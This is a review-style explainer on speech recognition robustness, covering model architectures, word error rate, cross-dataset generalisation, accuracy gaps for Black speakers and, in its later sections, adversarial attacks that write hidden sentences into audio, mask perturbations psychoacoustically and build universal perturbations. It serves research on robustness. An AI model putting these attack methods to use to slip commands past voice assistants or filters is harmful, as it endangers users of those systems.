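# Out-of-distribution generalisation and adversarial robustness in speech recognition models

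## How speech recognisers work and what robustness means

In automatic speech recognition, a computer converts recorded speech into text. People use it to caption videos, transcribe meetings and talk to voice assistants. A modern recogniser is usually a single neural network trained on recordings paired with transcripts. It is robust if it stays accurate when the speech differs from its training data.

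Robustness covers several properties, and a model can have one while lacking another. The most studied example is Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022 after training it on 680,000 hours of web audio. It makes far fewer errors on unfamiliar speakers and in noisy rooms than earlier models did. But Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, ruined many of its transcripts by adding sounds that a listener would barely notice.

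### From waveform to text

Digital audio is a list of numbers called samples, each recording the air pressure at the microphone at one instant. Speech models commonly use 16,000 samples per second. The steps below are the ones Whisper uses, as described in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022). Other recognisers differ in the details.

Whisper takes audio in 30-second segments of 480,000 samples each. The software slides a 25-millisecond window along the segment in steps of 10 milliseconds. At each step it measures the energy of the sound in 80 frequency bands and takes the logarithm. The bands are narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones, following the mel scale, a rough model of how people perceive pitch. The result is a log-mel spectrogram, in effect a picture of the sound about 3,000 columns wide and 80 rows high.

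An encoder then processes the picture. Two small convolutional layers halve the number of columns, leaving one position for every 20 milliseconds. A stack of Transformer layers (32 in the largest Whisper) then updates each position using information from all the others. The encoder outputs 1,500 vectors, each summarising the sound at one moment in context. A decoder turns these vectors into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

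Every step of this chain is differentiable, from the raw samples to the probability of the last token, so a computer can calculate how a tiny change to each of the 480,000 samples would raise or lower the probability of the correct transcript. An attacker uses the same calculus as training, but adjusts the audio instead of the model's weights. Earlier researchers had struggled to carry the calculation back through the frequency analysis, but Carlini and Wagner (2018) took it all the way to the raw samples in *Audio Adversarial Examples*.

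### Encoder-decoder, CTC and transducer models

The hard part of producing the text is aligning the sound with the words. A segment is represented by 1,500 vectors but contains perhaps 80 words, and the training transcripts do not mark which stretch of sound belongs to which word.

An encoder-decoder model such as Whisper never commits to an alignment. Its decoder writes one token at a time, and for each token an attention mechanism takes a weighted average of the encoder's vectors, with most of the weight on the relevant part of the audio. The probability of a transcript y given the audio x is a product over tokens:

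P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Because each token depends on those before it, the decoder also learns which words tend to follow which. This helps with mumbled speech, but models of this kind can produce plausible but wrong text where the audio is weak or ambiguous. *NLE* (2026), a paper on a faster alternative, gives this weakness as part of its motivation. Radford and colleagues saw something similar in early versions of Whisper, which filled in plausible but almost always incorrect names for the speakers. An early mistake can also cause later ones, since every later token depends on it.

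A connectionist temporal classification (CTC) model needs only an encoder and an output layer. It labels each frame, or encoder position, with a letter, a word piece or a special blank. A fixed rule then merges repeated labels and deletes the blanks. *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the letters s, e, e spread over ten frames. With a dot for the blank, the sequence "s · · e e · e e · ·" collapses to "see", and the blank between the two runs of e preserves the double letter. The model's probability for "see" is the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences that collapse to it. The probability of each sequence is the product of its frame-by-frame probabilities, so the label at one frame does not depend on the labels at other frames. This makes CTC fast, because all the frames can be labelled at once, but it also makes CTC models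 prone to linguistic mistakes. *Too Good to Be True* (2026), a study of using recognisers to evaluate speech-enhancement software, notes that developers often add a separate language model to compensate.

A transducer adds to the encoder a second network that takes the text so far as input. At each frame the model emits zero or more labels and then a blank, which moves it on to the next frame. The second network gives it some of the decoder's ability to model language, but the transducer still processes the audio strictly in order and can run on only the audio received so far. Li (2021) gives this as the main reason industry preferred transducers for live transcription, in *Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition*.

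### Word error rate

The usual score for a recogniser is its word error rate (WER). It counts the smallest number of word changes that separate the model's transcript from a reference transcript:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words in the reference. Suppose a speaker says "the train to Leeds leaves from platform nine at noon" and the model writes "the train to leads leaves from the platform nine noon". The model has substituted "leads" for "Leeds", inserted "the" before "platform" and deleted "at". Three errors in ten reference words give a WER of 30%.

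Word error rate (WER) can exceed 100%. If a model replaced ten spoken words with 25 wrong ones, it would make ten substitutions and fifteen insertions, for a WER of 250%. Scores above 100% do occur under adversarial attack, when the decoder keeps producing text unrelated to the audio.

WER is a crude measure because it counts every word error equally, although losing the name of the station matters much more to the passenger than losing "at". It also penalises harmless differences of style, such as "9" for "nine", so researchers standardise spelling, numbers and punctuation before they count errors. Radford and colleagues found that their standardisation cut WER by up to half on several datasets, usually because of a quirk in the reference transcripts. They also warned that a standardiser built by looking at Whisper's errors might favour Whisper. Small differences between WERs from separate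 studies therefore mean little. The useful measure of a disturbance's effect is WER degradation (WERD), which is the WER under the disturbance minus the WER on clean speech, in percentage points.

In *Open ASR Leaderboard*, Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) maintain a public comparison of recognisers on the same English test sets. In March 2026 the best model, an encoder-decoder from the company Cohere, had an average WER of 5.42%, and Whisper Large v3 had 7.44%. The best transducer ranked tenth and the best pure CTC model 34th, though both ran roughly twenty times as fast as Whisper. CTC models have since closed much of the gap in accuracy. In September 2026, *Design of the IBM Granite 5.0 TurboCTC ASR Model* (Kingsbury, Saon and colleagues, 2026) reported a small CTC model only 0.7% behind the leader.

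### Signal-to-noise ratio

The other number that recurs in this field is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which expresses how strong the speech is relative to whatever someone has added to it. Write x for the list of speech samples and δ for the list of added samples. The norm ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared samples, a measure of overall amplitude. Then, in decibels (dB),

SNR = 20 log₁₀ (‖x‖ / ‖δ‖)

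A higher SNR means the added sound is fainter relative to the speech. If the two are equally strong, their amplitude ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the SNR is 0 dB. At 40 dB the logarithm is 2, so the speech has 100 times the amplitude of the added sound. Energy is proportional to the square of amplitude, so the added sound has 1/10,000 of the speech's energy.

| SNR | Amplitude of the added sound, relative to the speech | Energy of the added sound, relative to the speech |
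|---|---|---|
| −5 dB | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 0 dB | equal | equal |
| 20 dB | 1/10 | 1/100 |
| 27 dB | 1/22 | 1/500 |
| 35 dB | 1/56 | 1/3,200 |
| 40 dB | 1/100 | 1/10,000 |

Ordinary and adversarial noise are at opposite ends of this table. Kingsbury and colleagues mixed noise into their training audio at SNRs between −5 and 20 dB. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) limits attacks to SNRs of at least 27 dB, and Olivier and Raj attacked Whisper at 35 and 40 dB.

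Decibel figures from different papers are not always comparable. Carlini and Wagner compare the loudest single samples of the perturbation and the speech, and report a mean of −31 dB. The SNR, which compares average levels, can be much lower than 31 dB because speech has high peaks and long quiet stretches, while a perturbation may stay near its peak throughout. If the speech peaks at five times its average level and the perturbation is perfectly steady, −31 dB corresponds to an SNR of about 17 dB.

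### Three tests with one name

Olivier and Raj separate three things that researchers measure under the name of robustness.

One is accuracy on new datasets, or out-of-distribution generalisation. The tester takes a model that has learned from some sources and gives it speech from others: meetings in place of audiobooks, say, or a regional accent that was rare in training. If the model has not trained on any part of the new dataset, this is a zero-shot evaluation. (A refinement called effective robustness asks how much better the model does on other datasets than its score on a reference dataset predicts.)

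Robustness can also mean accuracy under random or ambient noise. Radford and colleagues, for example, added either white noise or pub chatter to clean recordings and found that the WER rose as the SNR fell. The noise doesn't depend on the model, so the same pub recording could be used to test any recogniser.

Adversarial robustness is accuracy under a perturbation that someone has computed against this particular model in order to make it fail. The difference shows up when the three quantities stand side by side, with f for the model, n for random noise and ε for a limit on size:

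- New datasets: the average, over recordings x from a new source, of the error on x.
- Random noise: the average, over recordings x and noises n, of the error on x + n.
- Adversarial: the average, over recordings x, of the largest error on x + δ for any δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The adversarial test still averages over recordings, but for each recording it uses the worst addition that the limit permits. Without the limit, the test would be meaningless, because an attacker could drown out the speaker with a different sentence.

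A rough calculation suggests how much more harmful a worst-case change to the audio can be than a random one. Ten seconds of audio contain 160,000 samples. Suppose an added sound shifts each sample up or down by the same small amount. Suppose also that every sample influences the model's error equally, but the error increases when some samples go up and when others go down. Random shifts mostly cancel, so their combined effect is typically 400 times that of one shift (400 is the square root of 160,000). If every shift goes in the harmful direction, the combined effect is 160,000 times that of one shift, which is 400 times the typical random effect for an equally loud sound.

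The figure of 400 is an illustration, because real recognisers are not linear and their samples do not matter equally, but real recognisers do show the same pattern. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (2019) compares a computed sound with uniform random noise of the same peak amplitude. At one setting, the computed sound caused wrong transcripts 65% of the time, and the random noise did so far less often. Good performance in a noisy pub is therefore weak evidence about the worst case, even when the pub is much louder than the adversarial sound.

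### How an attacker finds the worst case

The search for a harmful perturbation is a constrained maximisation:

maximise L( f(x + δ), y ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here y is the correct transcript and L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Attackers use the loss because WER changes only in jumps, when a whole word changes, so it has no gradient to follow.

The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied on image classifiers. It begins at the original recording or a random point close by. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every audio sample, then moves each sample up or down by a small fixed step α, whichever direction raises the loss. If the perturbation has now grown past the limit, the method replaces it with the nearest one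 inside the limit, and this is the projection. Where the limit applies to each sample separately, projecting means clipping the samples that overshoot. Where it applies to the overall norm, projecting means turning the whole perturbation down. Then the cycle starts again, for tens or hundreds of rounds. For a limit on each sample, one round is

x_new = Project[ x_old + α · sign( gradient of L at x_old ) ]

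(The loss goes up, so "descent" is a slightly odd name. It refers to descent on the negative of the loss.)

PGD finds a harmful perturbation, but not necessarily the worst one. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were very similar. They conjectured that no other method based on gradients alone would do much better. This is decent evidence, but it comes from handwritten digits and tiny photographs, and they did not rule out isolated points with a much higher loss. A successful attack therefore shows that a model is vulnerable to perturbations of that size, but an attack may fail only because the search was poor.

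All this assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. This is realistic for Whisper because OpenAI published its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights and can at most submit audio and read the transcripts. A common workaround is transfer, which means computing the perturbation on one model and using it on another. Nafez and colleagues study transfer when a company adapts a public model and keeps the adapted version private. The attacker computes the perturbation on the public original without querying the private version.

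Attacks also differ in their aim. In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants any wrong transcript, which is the goal of the maximisation above. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a sentence, puts it in place of y and minimises the loss. This is harder because the model must output that specific sentence rather than almost any wrong one. Some papers report WER for targeted attacks relative to the chosen sentence, so a *low* number means that the attack worked.

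Untargeted attacks on speech recognisers matter when they make most of the words wrong, because the transcript is then useless. Olivier and Raj point out that someone could use such an attack to get hateful audio past an automatic filter. Carlini and Wagner thought untargeted attacks on speech were usually not interesting, since making a recogniser misspell one word does little for anybody, and Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) took the same view in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*. Their reasoning holds only when the damage is limited to a spelling mistake.

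Attackers design most perturbations for a single recording. A universal perturbation is one fixed sound that disrupts recognition of many recordings. The attacker finds it by maximising the average loss over a collection of recordings, then tests it on new ones. It generally has to be louder because it is not tailored to any one recording, but the attacker can prepare it in advance and needs no further computation for each new speaker.

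### Why a high SNR does not mean inaudible

An attacker usually wants people not to notice the perturbation, but SNR is an imperfect measure of whether they will. It totals the energy over the whole recording, whereas what people hear depends on how sounds overlap in time and frequency. For example, a steady hiss can be inaudible during a loud vowel but noticeable in the pause that follows. This effect is called auditory masking, in which a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies and times impossible to hear. Attackers can exploit it, as in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025), whose method computes a masking threshold for each short stretch of time and each frequency band, and keeps the perturbation's power below the threshold everywhere.

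Qin and colleagues had tested the idea on about 80 people recruited online. Listeners were asked whether a clip contained any background noise, and said yes for 19% of the clean clips. They said yes for 66% of clips made with Carlini and Wagner's method, which keeps the perturbation quiet but ignores masking. For clips whose perturbation stayed under the masking threshold, they said yes 23% of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from the rate for clean audio. The final stage of the masking method did not cap amplitude, so the perturbations that people failed to hear were not necessarily the quieter ones. The attack faced a harder test when listeners compared clips directly. They judged a clean clip and its masked version identical 76% of the time, compared with 85% for two copies of the same clip.

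Those results are for files that go straight into the model. In simulated rooms, where echoes distort the sound, the same masked perturbations never produced the target sentence. Qin and colleagues made other perturbations that produced it about half the time despite the echoes, but 83% of listeners then heard noise, even with masking.

Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, compared the usual distortion measures, including SNR, with the judgements of 18 listeners and concluded that the measures do not reliably reflect what people hear. Earlier papers had treated any perturbation below −32 dB on the peak-amplitude scale as acceptable, but the study's demonstration page has clips around and below that level in which the perturbation is easy to detect. The experiment used one-second spoken commands, and each perturbation had to work on every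 recording of a given command, which takes more energy. When Vadillo and Santana computed a separate perturbation for each recording, they could not hear it.

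## Two weaknesses found separately, 2015–2021

Between 2015 and 2021, some researchers studied why speech recognisers with excellent scores on standard tests did badly on other speech, while others worked out how to deliberately make recognisers fail. Both groups used the same few public datasets and sometimes closely related models, but they almost never measured the two kinds of failure together.

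### Human-level scores on audiobooks

For most of this period, researchers measured progress on LibriSpeech, a public collection of audiobook recordings. It has 960 hours for training and separate test sets of easier recordings (test-clean) and harder ones (test-other). In 2015 the Chinese company Baidu trained a CTC model on 11,940 hours of English, including LibriSpeech, and got a WER of 5.33% on test-clean, compared with 5.83% for people.

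The human figure came from crowd workers. Two of them transcribed each clip of about five seconds, and the Baidu team behind *Deep Speech 2* (2015) kept the better attempt. The workers could replay a clip as often as they liked and spent 27 seconds on it on average. "Human-level" therefore meant the level of a fairly careful amateur, and only on speech like the speech the model had trained on. Elsewhere the people usually won:

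| Test speech | Deep Speech 2, WER (%) | Crowd workers, WER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech test-clean | 5.33 | 5.83 |
| LibriSpeech test-other | 13.25 | 12.69 |
| American and Canadian accents | 7.55 | 4.85 |
| British, Irish, South African, Australian and New Zealand accents | 13.56 | 8.15 |
| Accents from non-English-speaking Europe | 17.55 | 12.76 |
| Indian accents | 22.44 | 22.15 |
| News read aloud in quiet | 3.34 | 3.46 |
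| News read aloud on buses and streets and in cafés | 21.79 | 11.84 |

The Baidu team also trained one model design on between 1% and 100% of the data. Each tenfold increase in hours cut the WER by about 40% on both ordinary and noisy speech. More hours of the same mixture therefore didn't make the model less sensitive to noise, and its WER on noisy speech stayed at roughly 1.6 times its WER on ordinary speech. The team suspected that the number of different speakers, microphones, rooms and background noises mattered as much as the number of hours, but it didn't have the labels to check.

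Baidu's English audio included 3,600 hours of long clips with transcripts that matched only roughly. The team used an existing recogniser to line the text up with the sound, then trained a classifier to throw out bad matches. This cut the transcripts' error rate from 17% to 5% and kept just over half of the examples.

Error rates on test-clean kept falling. Chan, Park and colleagues (2021), in *SpeechStew*, list 1.4% as the best published result, about a quarter of Baidu's figure. The model that achieved it learned from LibriSpeech and from extra unlabelled audio similar to LibriSpeech. Accuracy on other speech improved much less. Radford and colleagues (2022) found that models trained on LibriSpeech could match or beat a person on its clean recordings and still make roughly twice as many errors as that person on other datasets.

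### Training on one dataset and testing on another

The natural experiment is to train one model design on each dataset in turn and test every resulting model on all of them. Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Evaluation in ASR*, did this at Facebook with a CTC model of 270 million parameters. They used five public English datasets: news articles read aloud from the *Wall Street Journal*, TED talks, Common Voice (volunteers reading Wikipedia text on their own equipment), LibriSpeech, and telephone conversations from the Switchboard and Fisher collections. A sixth model trained on all five together. These are the WERs in percent, without a separate language model:

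| Training data | News | TED talks | Common Voice | LibriSpeech test-clean | Average over the five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (82 hours) | 11.7 | 42.1 | 78.0 | 32.7 | 50.4 |
| TED talks (452 hours) | 9.9 | 7.9 | 36.7 | 12.4 | 20.0 |
| Common Voice (693 hours) | 9.7 | 47.0 | 15.4 | 36.3 | 31.2 |
| LibriSpeech (960 hours) | 7.9 | 13.0 | 29.9 | 2.7 | 17.4 |
| Telephone (2,300 hours) | 9.5 | 12.4 | 50.7 | 14.4 | 20.6 |
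| All five | 2.0 | 5.7 | 13.2 | 2.5 | 6.6 |

The model trained on LibriSpeech made eleven times as many errors on Common Voice as on test-clean. On Switchboard telephone calls, its word error rate was 27.6%, against 6.9% for the model trained on telephone speech. The news dataset was so small that every other model did better than the news model on the news test.

The joint model did better than each specialist on that specialist's own dataset, so a recogniser does not have to lose accuracy on one of these datasets to do well on the others. But the joint model had trained on part of every dataset in the table, so these results are weak evidence of how it handles unfamiliar speech. Two further tests measured this more directly. One used CHiME-6, a set of conversations recorded in people's homes by distant microphones. The LibriSpeech model had a WER of 79.6%, the telephone model 67.0% and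 the joint model 56.9%. Adding noise and artificial echo to the joint model's training audio lowered its WER to 51.7%. A strong system trained on CHiME-6 itself had a WER of 38.6%.

The other test used videos from social media, which Facebook had transcribed for its own use. On the noisy portion, the WERs were 37.6% for the LibriSpeech model, 22.4% for the joint model and 19.1% for a model trained on 5,000 hours of such videos. One hour of transcribed video lowered the joint model's WER to 19.2%. The TED model beat the telephone model on all three portions of the video test, even though it had a fifth as much training data.

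Likhomanenko and colleagues then asked which public test set best predicted a model's WER on the videos. Individually, TED talks were the best predictor, accounting for about 90% of the variation between models, and Common Voice was the worst, at 20%. When they fitted all the test sets together, LibriSpeech test-clean, on which the field had spent five years lowering its error rate, received a weight of zero. That fit used only six models, so the exact ranking of the test sets is uncertain.

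### Black speakers and commercial recognisers

Commercial recognisers had large gaps in accuracy too. In 2020 Koenecke and colleagues tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 42 white and 73 Black speakers. RAIN News reported that the average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

The averages understate the problem for Black speakers. The recognisers got at least half the words wrong in more than 20% of the roughly 15-second samples from Black speakers, compared with less than 2% of those from white speakers, according to Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers*. Errors were most common for Black men, and the disparity was larger for speakers who used more African American Vernacular English.

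Despite that last pattern, the difficulty had to lie mainly in how the systems handled sound, rather than in unfamiliar grammar and vocabulary. When the researchers compared identical phrases spoken by Black and white interviewees, the gap was just as large. They recommended more varied training data, much as Baidu's team had suspected five years earlier.

Later systems have not removed the disparity. In *Decoding disparities*, Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024) tested recognisers on conversations between nurses and patients in home care. Two Amazon services, the open model wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper all did significantly worse for Black patients than for white ones, according to *Beyond Time Saved*, a 2026 article on software that writes nurses' notes.

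### Mixing all the public data

If narrow training data was the problem, the easiest remedy was to pool existing datasets. Chan and colleagues at Google combined seven public datasets into about 5,100 hours of speech. Besides the kinds of speech in Facebook's experiment, the mixture included 100 hours of recorded meetings and 50 hours of television news. They did not rebalance it or tell the model which dataset a recording came from. They trained transducers of 100 million and one billion parameters on the mixture and called the result SpeechStew.

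The mixture helped most where a dataset was small. Compared with models of the same size trained on one dataset each, the smaller SpeechStew model cut WER from 28.2% to 1.3% on read news and from 26.1% to 9.0% on meetings recorded through headsets. On LibriSpeech test-clean, WER fell only from 2.1% to 2.0%, so that test set alone would not have shown most of the benefit.

Chan and colleagues also tested their models on unfamiliar speech from CHiME-6. In a zero-shot evaluation, the smaller model had a WER of 57.2% and the larger model 53.7%. Both did better than a model trained only on the 40 hours of CHiME-6, which had a WER of 66.7%, but they still made more than one error for every two words. After a few thousand steps of further training on CHiME-6, the larger model reached 38.9%, matching the best older system.

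The larger model learned well only after preliminary training on 60,000 hours of unlabelled audiobooks. It then beat the smaller one on LibriSpeech and Common Voice but did slightly worse on meetings, telephone calls and TED talks. Chan and colleagues thought the preliminary training might have biased it towards audiobook-style speech.

### Effective robustness

All these numbers are hard to interpret because better models usually do better on every test. A lower WER on unfamiliar speech may only mean that the model is better in general. Researchers working on images had the same problem and found a way to separate general improvement from robustness to unfamiliar data.

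In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) used ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. Some of the same researchers had earlier rebuilt its test set from new photographs by following the original procedure. People do about equally well on the original and the replica, but every model does worse on the replica. The drop is so regular that ordinary models fall almost exactly on a line when each model's accuracy on the original is plotted against its accuracy on the replica.

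This line is the baseline. Write acc₁(f) for the accuracy of a model f on the reference test, acc₂(f) for its accuracy on the shifted test, and β for the function that turns a reference accuracy into the shifted accuracy that an ordinary model would have. Then effective robustness is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Taori and colleagues rescaled both axes with the logit function, ln(p / (1 − p)), because gaining one percentage point is much harder near 100% than near 50%. They then found β by fitting a straight line to the models that nobody had tried to make robust. Such a model has ρ near zero, however accurate it is.

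Suppose that ordinary models with 80% accuracy on the reference test get 68% on the shifted one, and that those with 90% get 80%. Model A scores 80% on the reference test and 75% on the shifted one, so its ρ is +7 points. Model B scores 90% and 76%, so its ρ is −4 points. B is more accurate on both tests, but something about how A was built makes it do better on new data than its reference accuracy predicts, while B does worse than predicted.

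A high ρ is no use if the method that produced it ruins the model. Taori and colleagues therefore added relative robustness, τ, which compares a model f′ with the same model before the treatment:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

A useful treatment should raise both. (Radford and colleagues later carried effective robustness over to speech, with LibriSpeech as the reference.)

### What helped the image models

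The image study covered 204 models under 213 test conditions. Of these, 86 models used methods meant to make them robust, which were special data augmentation, changes to the architecture, or adversarial training, in which the model learns from images perturbed by an attack such as PGD. Another 30 were trained on far more data than ImageNet contains.

On datasets collected in a new way, such as the replica, the treatments did almost nothing. Among the more accurate models, those clearly above the line had mostly been trained on much larger datasets, and even they were not far above it. A model trained on a billion Instagram images had a ρ of 1.5 points on the replica. In the best case overall, the drop narrowed from 8.6 points to 7.5. More data did not always help, since one model trained on 300 million images, about 300 times the usual number, had a ρ of −0.23.

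Taori and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of quantity by training on random fractions of ImageNet, down to one thirty-second. Accuracy fell, but the models stayed on the same line relating accuracy on the standard test to accuracy on shifted data. Removing whole categories of object had the same effect. So more samples from one source make a model more accurate without making it more robust, at least at that scale, and the team suggested that the diversity or quality of the large datasets might be what mattered. The speech results fit this reading, since Baidu's tenfold increases in data had also left the gap between noisy and ordinary speech unchanged.

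Results for adversarially trained models were more mixed. One kind of test took 20 or so neighbouring frames from each video clip, nearly identical to the human eye, and scored a model on the frame it handled worst. On two such tests, the adversarially trained models had an average ρ of 6.7 and 4.9 points, so they were noticeably steadier from frame to frame than their accuracy predicted. But their average τ was −8.5 and −0.7 points. Adversarial training had lowered their accuracy so much that they were still less accurate on the worst frame than models trained without it.

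One adversarially trained model was an exception. On a test made of paintings, sculptures and other renderings of familiar objects, it had a ρ of 22.7 points and a positive τ of 5.7. Adversarial training can evidently help with some natural shifts, but it did not help in general. Across the treated models and those with extra data, effective robustness on the replica had a correlation of −0.05 with effective robustness to PGD attacks and 0.24 with effective robustness to random corruptions such as blur and simulated fog.

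### Writing a chosen sentence into a recording

Nicholas Carlini, a co-author of the image study, had already published the best-known attack on a speech recogniser, with David Wagner. They attacked Mozilla's open-source version of DeepSpeech, a CTC model whose successor had beaten Baidu's crowd workers. Earlier targeted attacks had either synthesised new audio, which often sounded like noise, or could only produce transcriptions that sounded similar to the original phrase. Carlini and Wagner wanted to alter any recording so that the model would transcribe it as any sentence they chose.

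Let t be the chosen sentence. They looked for the perturbation δ that solves

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · L( f(x + δ), t ) with the peak level of δ at or below τ

Here L is the CTC loss, which is small when the model gives t a high probability, and c sets the weight on producing the sentence relative to keeping the perturbation quiet. (In this formula τ is a limit on loudness, not relative robustness.) The search starts with a high limit and lowers it each time it finds a perturbation that works, until it can no longer produce the sentence.

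The test used 100 Common Voice recordings, each with ten incorrect target sentences. The attack made DeepSpeech output the exact target sentence in every case. Each search took about an hour on one graphics card. Longer targets needed louder perturbations, by about 0.1 dB per extra letter. The method could also make DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as speech, but the perturbation had to be about 11 dB louder than for speech recordings. Making the model output nothing was easiest, and a perturbation more than 45 dB quieter than the speech was enough for any phrase.

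Carlini and Wagner made the attack quieter by replacing the CTC loss, which keeps raising the probability of target letters that are already the model's first choice and so makes the perturbation louder than necessary. Their new loss stops pushing a letter once it is the first choice, and this lowered the mean level of the perturbation from −31 to −38 dB. The quieter perturbations were reliable only against a decoder that takes the most likely label at each frame. When the decoder compared several candidate transcripts, the output tended to be close to the target sentence but not exact.

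### Hiding the perturbation beneath the speech

Those perturbations were faint but audible. Two other groups tried to hide them with auditory masking, on models built quite differently from each other.

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, attacked Kaldi, a widely used toolkit of an older design. A neural network in Kaldi estimates which phonetic unit each frame contains, and a separate search then finds the most likely words. MP3 compression uses the limits of human hearing to discard the parts of a recording that listeners cannot hear, and the researchers borrowed this method to place their changes to the audio in those parts.

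Those limits made the attack much harder. Without them, Kaldi's output had a word error rate of only 1.4% measured against the chosen sentence. With them, the rate rose to 64%, even when the added sound was allowed to exceed the limits by 20 dB. The group had at first spaced the new sentence evenly across the recording. They reduced the rate to 36% by calculating which stretch of the recording could most easily carry each part of the sentence. With looser limits and more computation, the attack succeeded in up to 98% of cases, and a ten-second clip took less than two minutes.

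Twenty-two listeners in a soundproof room typed out what they heard in the original and altered recordings. Their WER was 12.6% for both, and nobody made out a hidden sentence. In a separate test, listeners heard the versions side by side and usually rated the original higher. The alteration was therefore audible in direct comparison with the original, but it did not make the speaker harder to understand.

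Qin and colleagues attacked Lingvo, an encoder-decoder model trained on LibriSpeech. They found that a large perturbation was very hard to push under the masking threshold, so they worked in two stages. The first was essentially Carlini and Wagner's attack, which finds a small perturbation that works. The second removed the limit on amplitude and minimised

L( f(x + δ), t ) + α · (average amount by which δ exceeds the masking threshold)

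The weight α rose when the attack was succeeding and fell when it was not. The attack succeeded on all 1,000 recordings tested, using 1,000 sentences from other recordings as targets. By comparison, Lingvo transcribed only 59% of the unaltered recordings without a mistake.

By 2019, targeted attacks had succeeded against a CTC model, an encoder-decoder model and an older type of system. None of these architectures gave real protection against an attacker who had the model's weights.

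### One sound for many recordings

All of these attacks required a new search for every recording. Carlini and Wagner had left open whether a universal perturbation, one that works across recordings, existed for audio. Neekhara and colleagues showed in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* that it did, for the easier aim of causing any wrong transcript.

Their sound was about nine seconds long. The algorithm went through 5,000 Common Voice clips in turn. For each clip that the current sound did not yet disrupt, it computed the smallest addition that would, added this to the sound, and limited the result to the permitted amplitude. They counted a success only when the new transcript differed from the old one by at least half its length in characters, so a spelling mistake did not count.

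On recordings that the algorithm had not used, the sound succeeded 89% of the time at a peak level about 32 dB below the speech, and 56% of the time at 42 dB below. With only 1,000 clips, the attacker could achieve a success rate of about 80% at an intermediate level. DeepSpeech evidently had weaknesses that were common to most recordings.

### Other models and real rooms

The threat was limited partly because an attacker usually needed the weights of the exact model. Perturbations for images often transfer from one classifier to another, but *SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks on speech systems, noted that most papers on speech had not tested for transfer and that attempts to achieve it had largely failed. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) describes earlier work in which targeted perturbations did not transfer between two copies of Deep Speech 2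 that differed only in the random seed used for training. Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, also found limited transfer between DeepSpeech and a Transformer encoder-decoder.

Untargeted attacks transferred between models better than targeted ones. Neekhara and colleagues computed their universal sound on DeepSpeech and tested it on a recogniser based on a different architecture, WaveNet. It succeeded 27% of the time at the quiet level of −38 dB and 63% of the time at −30 dB, compared with 72% and 88% on DeepSpeech. The better transfer is not very surprising, since untargeted attacks are easier in the first place.

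Researchers also disagreed about why targeted attacks failed to transfer. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) argued that the failed perturbations might simply have been fitted too closely to DeepSpeech. It cited CommanderSong, an attack that hides commands in music. Its designers had made their perturbations robust to random noise, and some then transferred from Kaldi to a product of the Chinese company iFlytek. On this view, better attacks could fix the weak transfer. The issue was still open in October 2026, when Nafez and colleagues described transfer between speech recognisers as significantly underexplored and highly dependent on architecture.

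The other limit was that Carlini and Wagner's perturbations did not work when played over the air. An attacker who wants to command a voice assistant has to play the sound through a loudspeaker, and the room adds echoes and noise. Even random noise too faint to disturb the transcription of normal speech was enough to break the perturbations. Raising a perturbation's level by about 10 dB could make it withstand such noise, and raising it by about 15 dB could make it withstand MP3 compression.

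Qin and colleagues passed the audio through a randomly chosen simulated room at each step of the search, so that the final perturbation would work in rooms of many shapes. In 100 new simulated rooms, these perturbations produced the target sentence 63–65% of the time when the attackers did not try to mask them. Qin and colleagues reported that they had not got the perturbations to work in real rooms.

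Other researchers had played attacks through real loudspeakers, but had to accept other limitations. According to Qin and colleagues, one such attack managed only phrases of two or three words, and one of its perturbations was louder than the recording it was added to. *How voice assistants follow inaudible commands*, the Horst Görtz Institute's account of later research by Schönherr's group, describes an over-the-air attack that needs no information about the room. The attack had yet to be tested on commercial voice assistants.

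### Expectations in 2021

Just before web-scale training began, attack researchers had good reason to think that anyone with a model's weights could make it output almost any transcript. They also had some reason to think that such attacks mattered little outside the laboratory. Carlini and Wagner had described the real-world threat from their perturbations as limited, though they expected it to grow.

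Researchers agreed that speech recognition models struggled with unfamiliar speech, but they disagreed about what to do. Likhomanenko and colleagues wanted researchers to report results on several datasets, including at least TED talks. Chan and colleagues concluded that the field should train larger networks on all the data it could find. Taori and colleagues were less hopeful about data, at least for images. Diverse data was the only thing that had helped across their tests, but a thousandfold increase in data had left most of the accuracy gap between familiar and unfamiliar images. They thought that closing it would probably take new algorithms.

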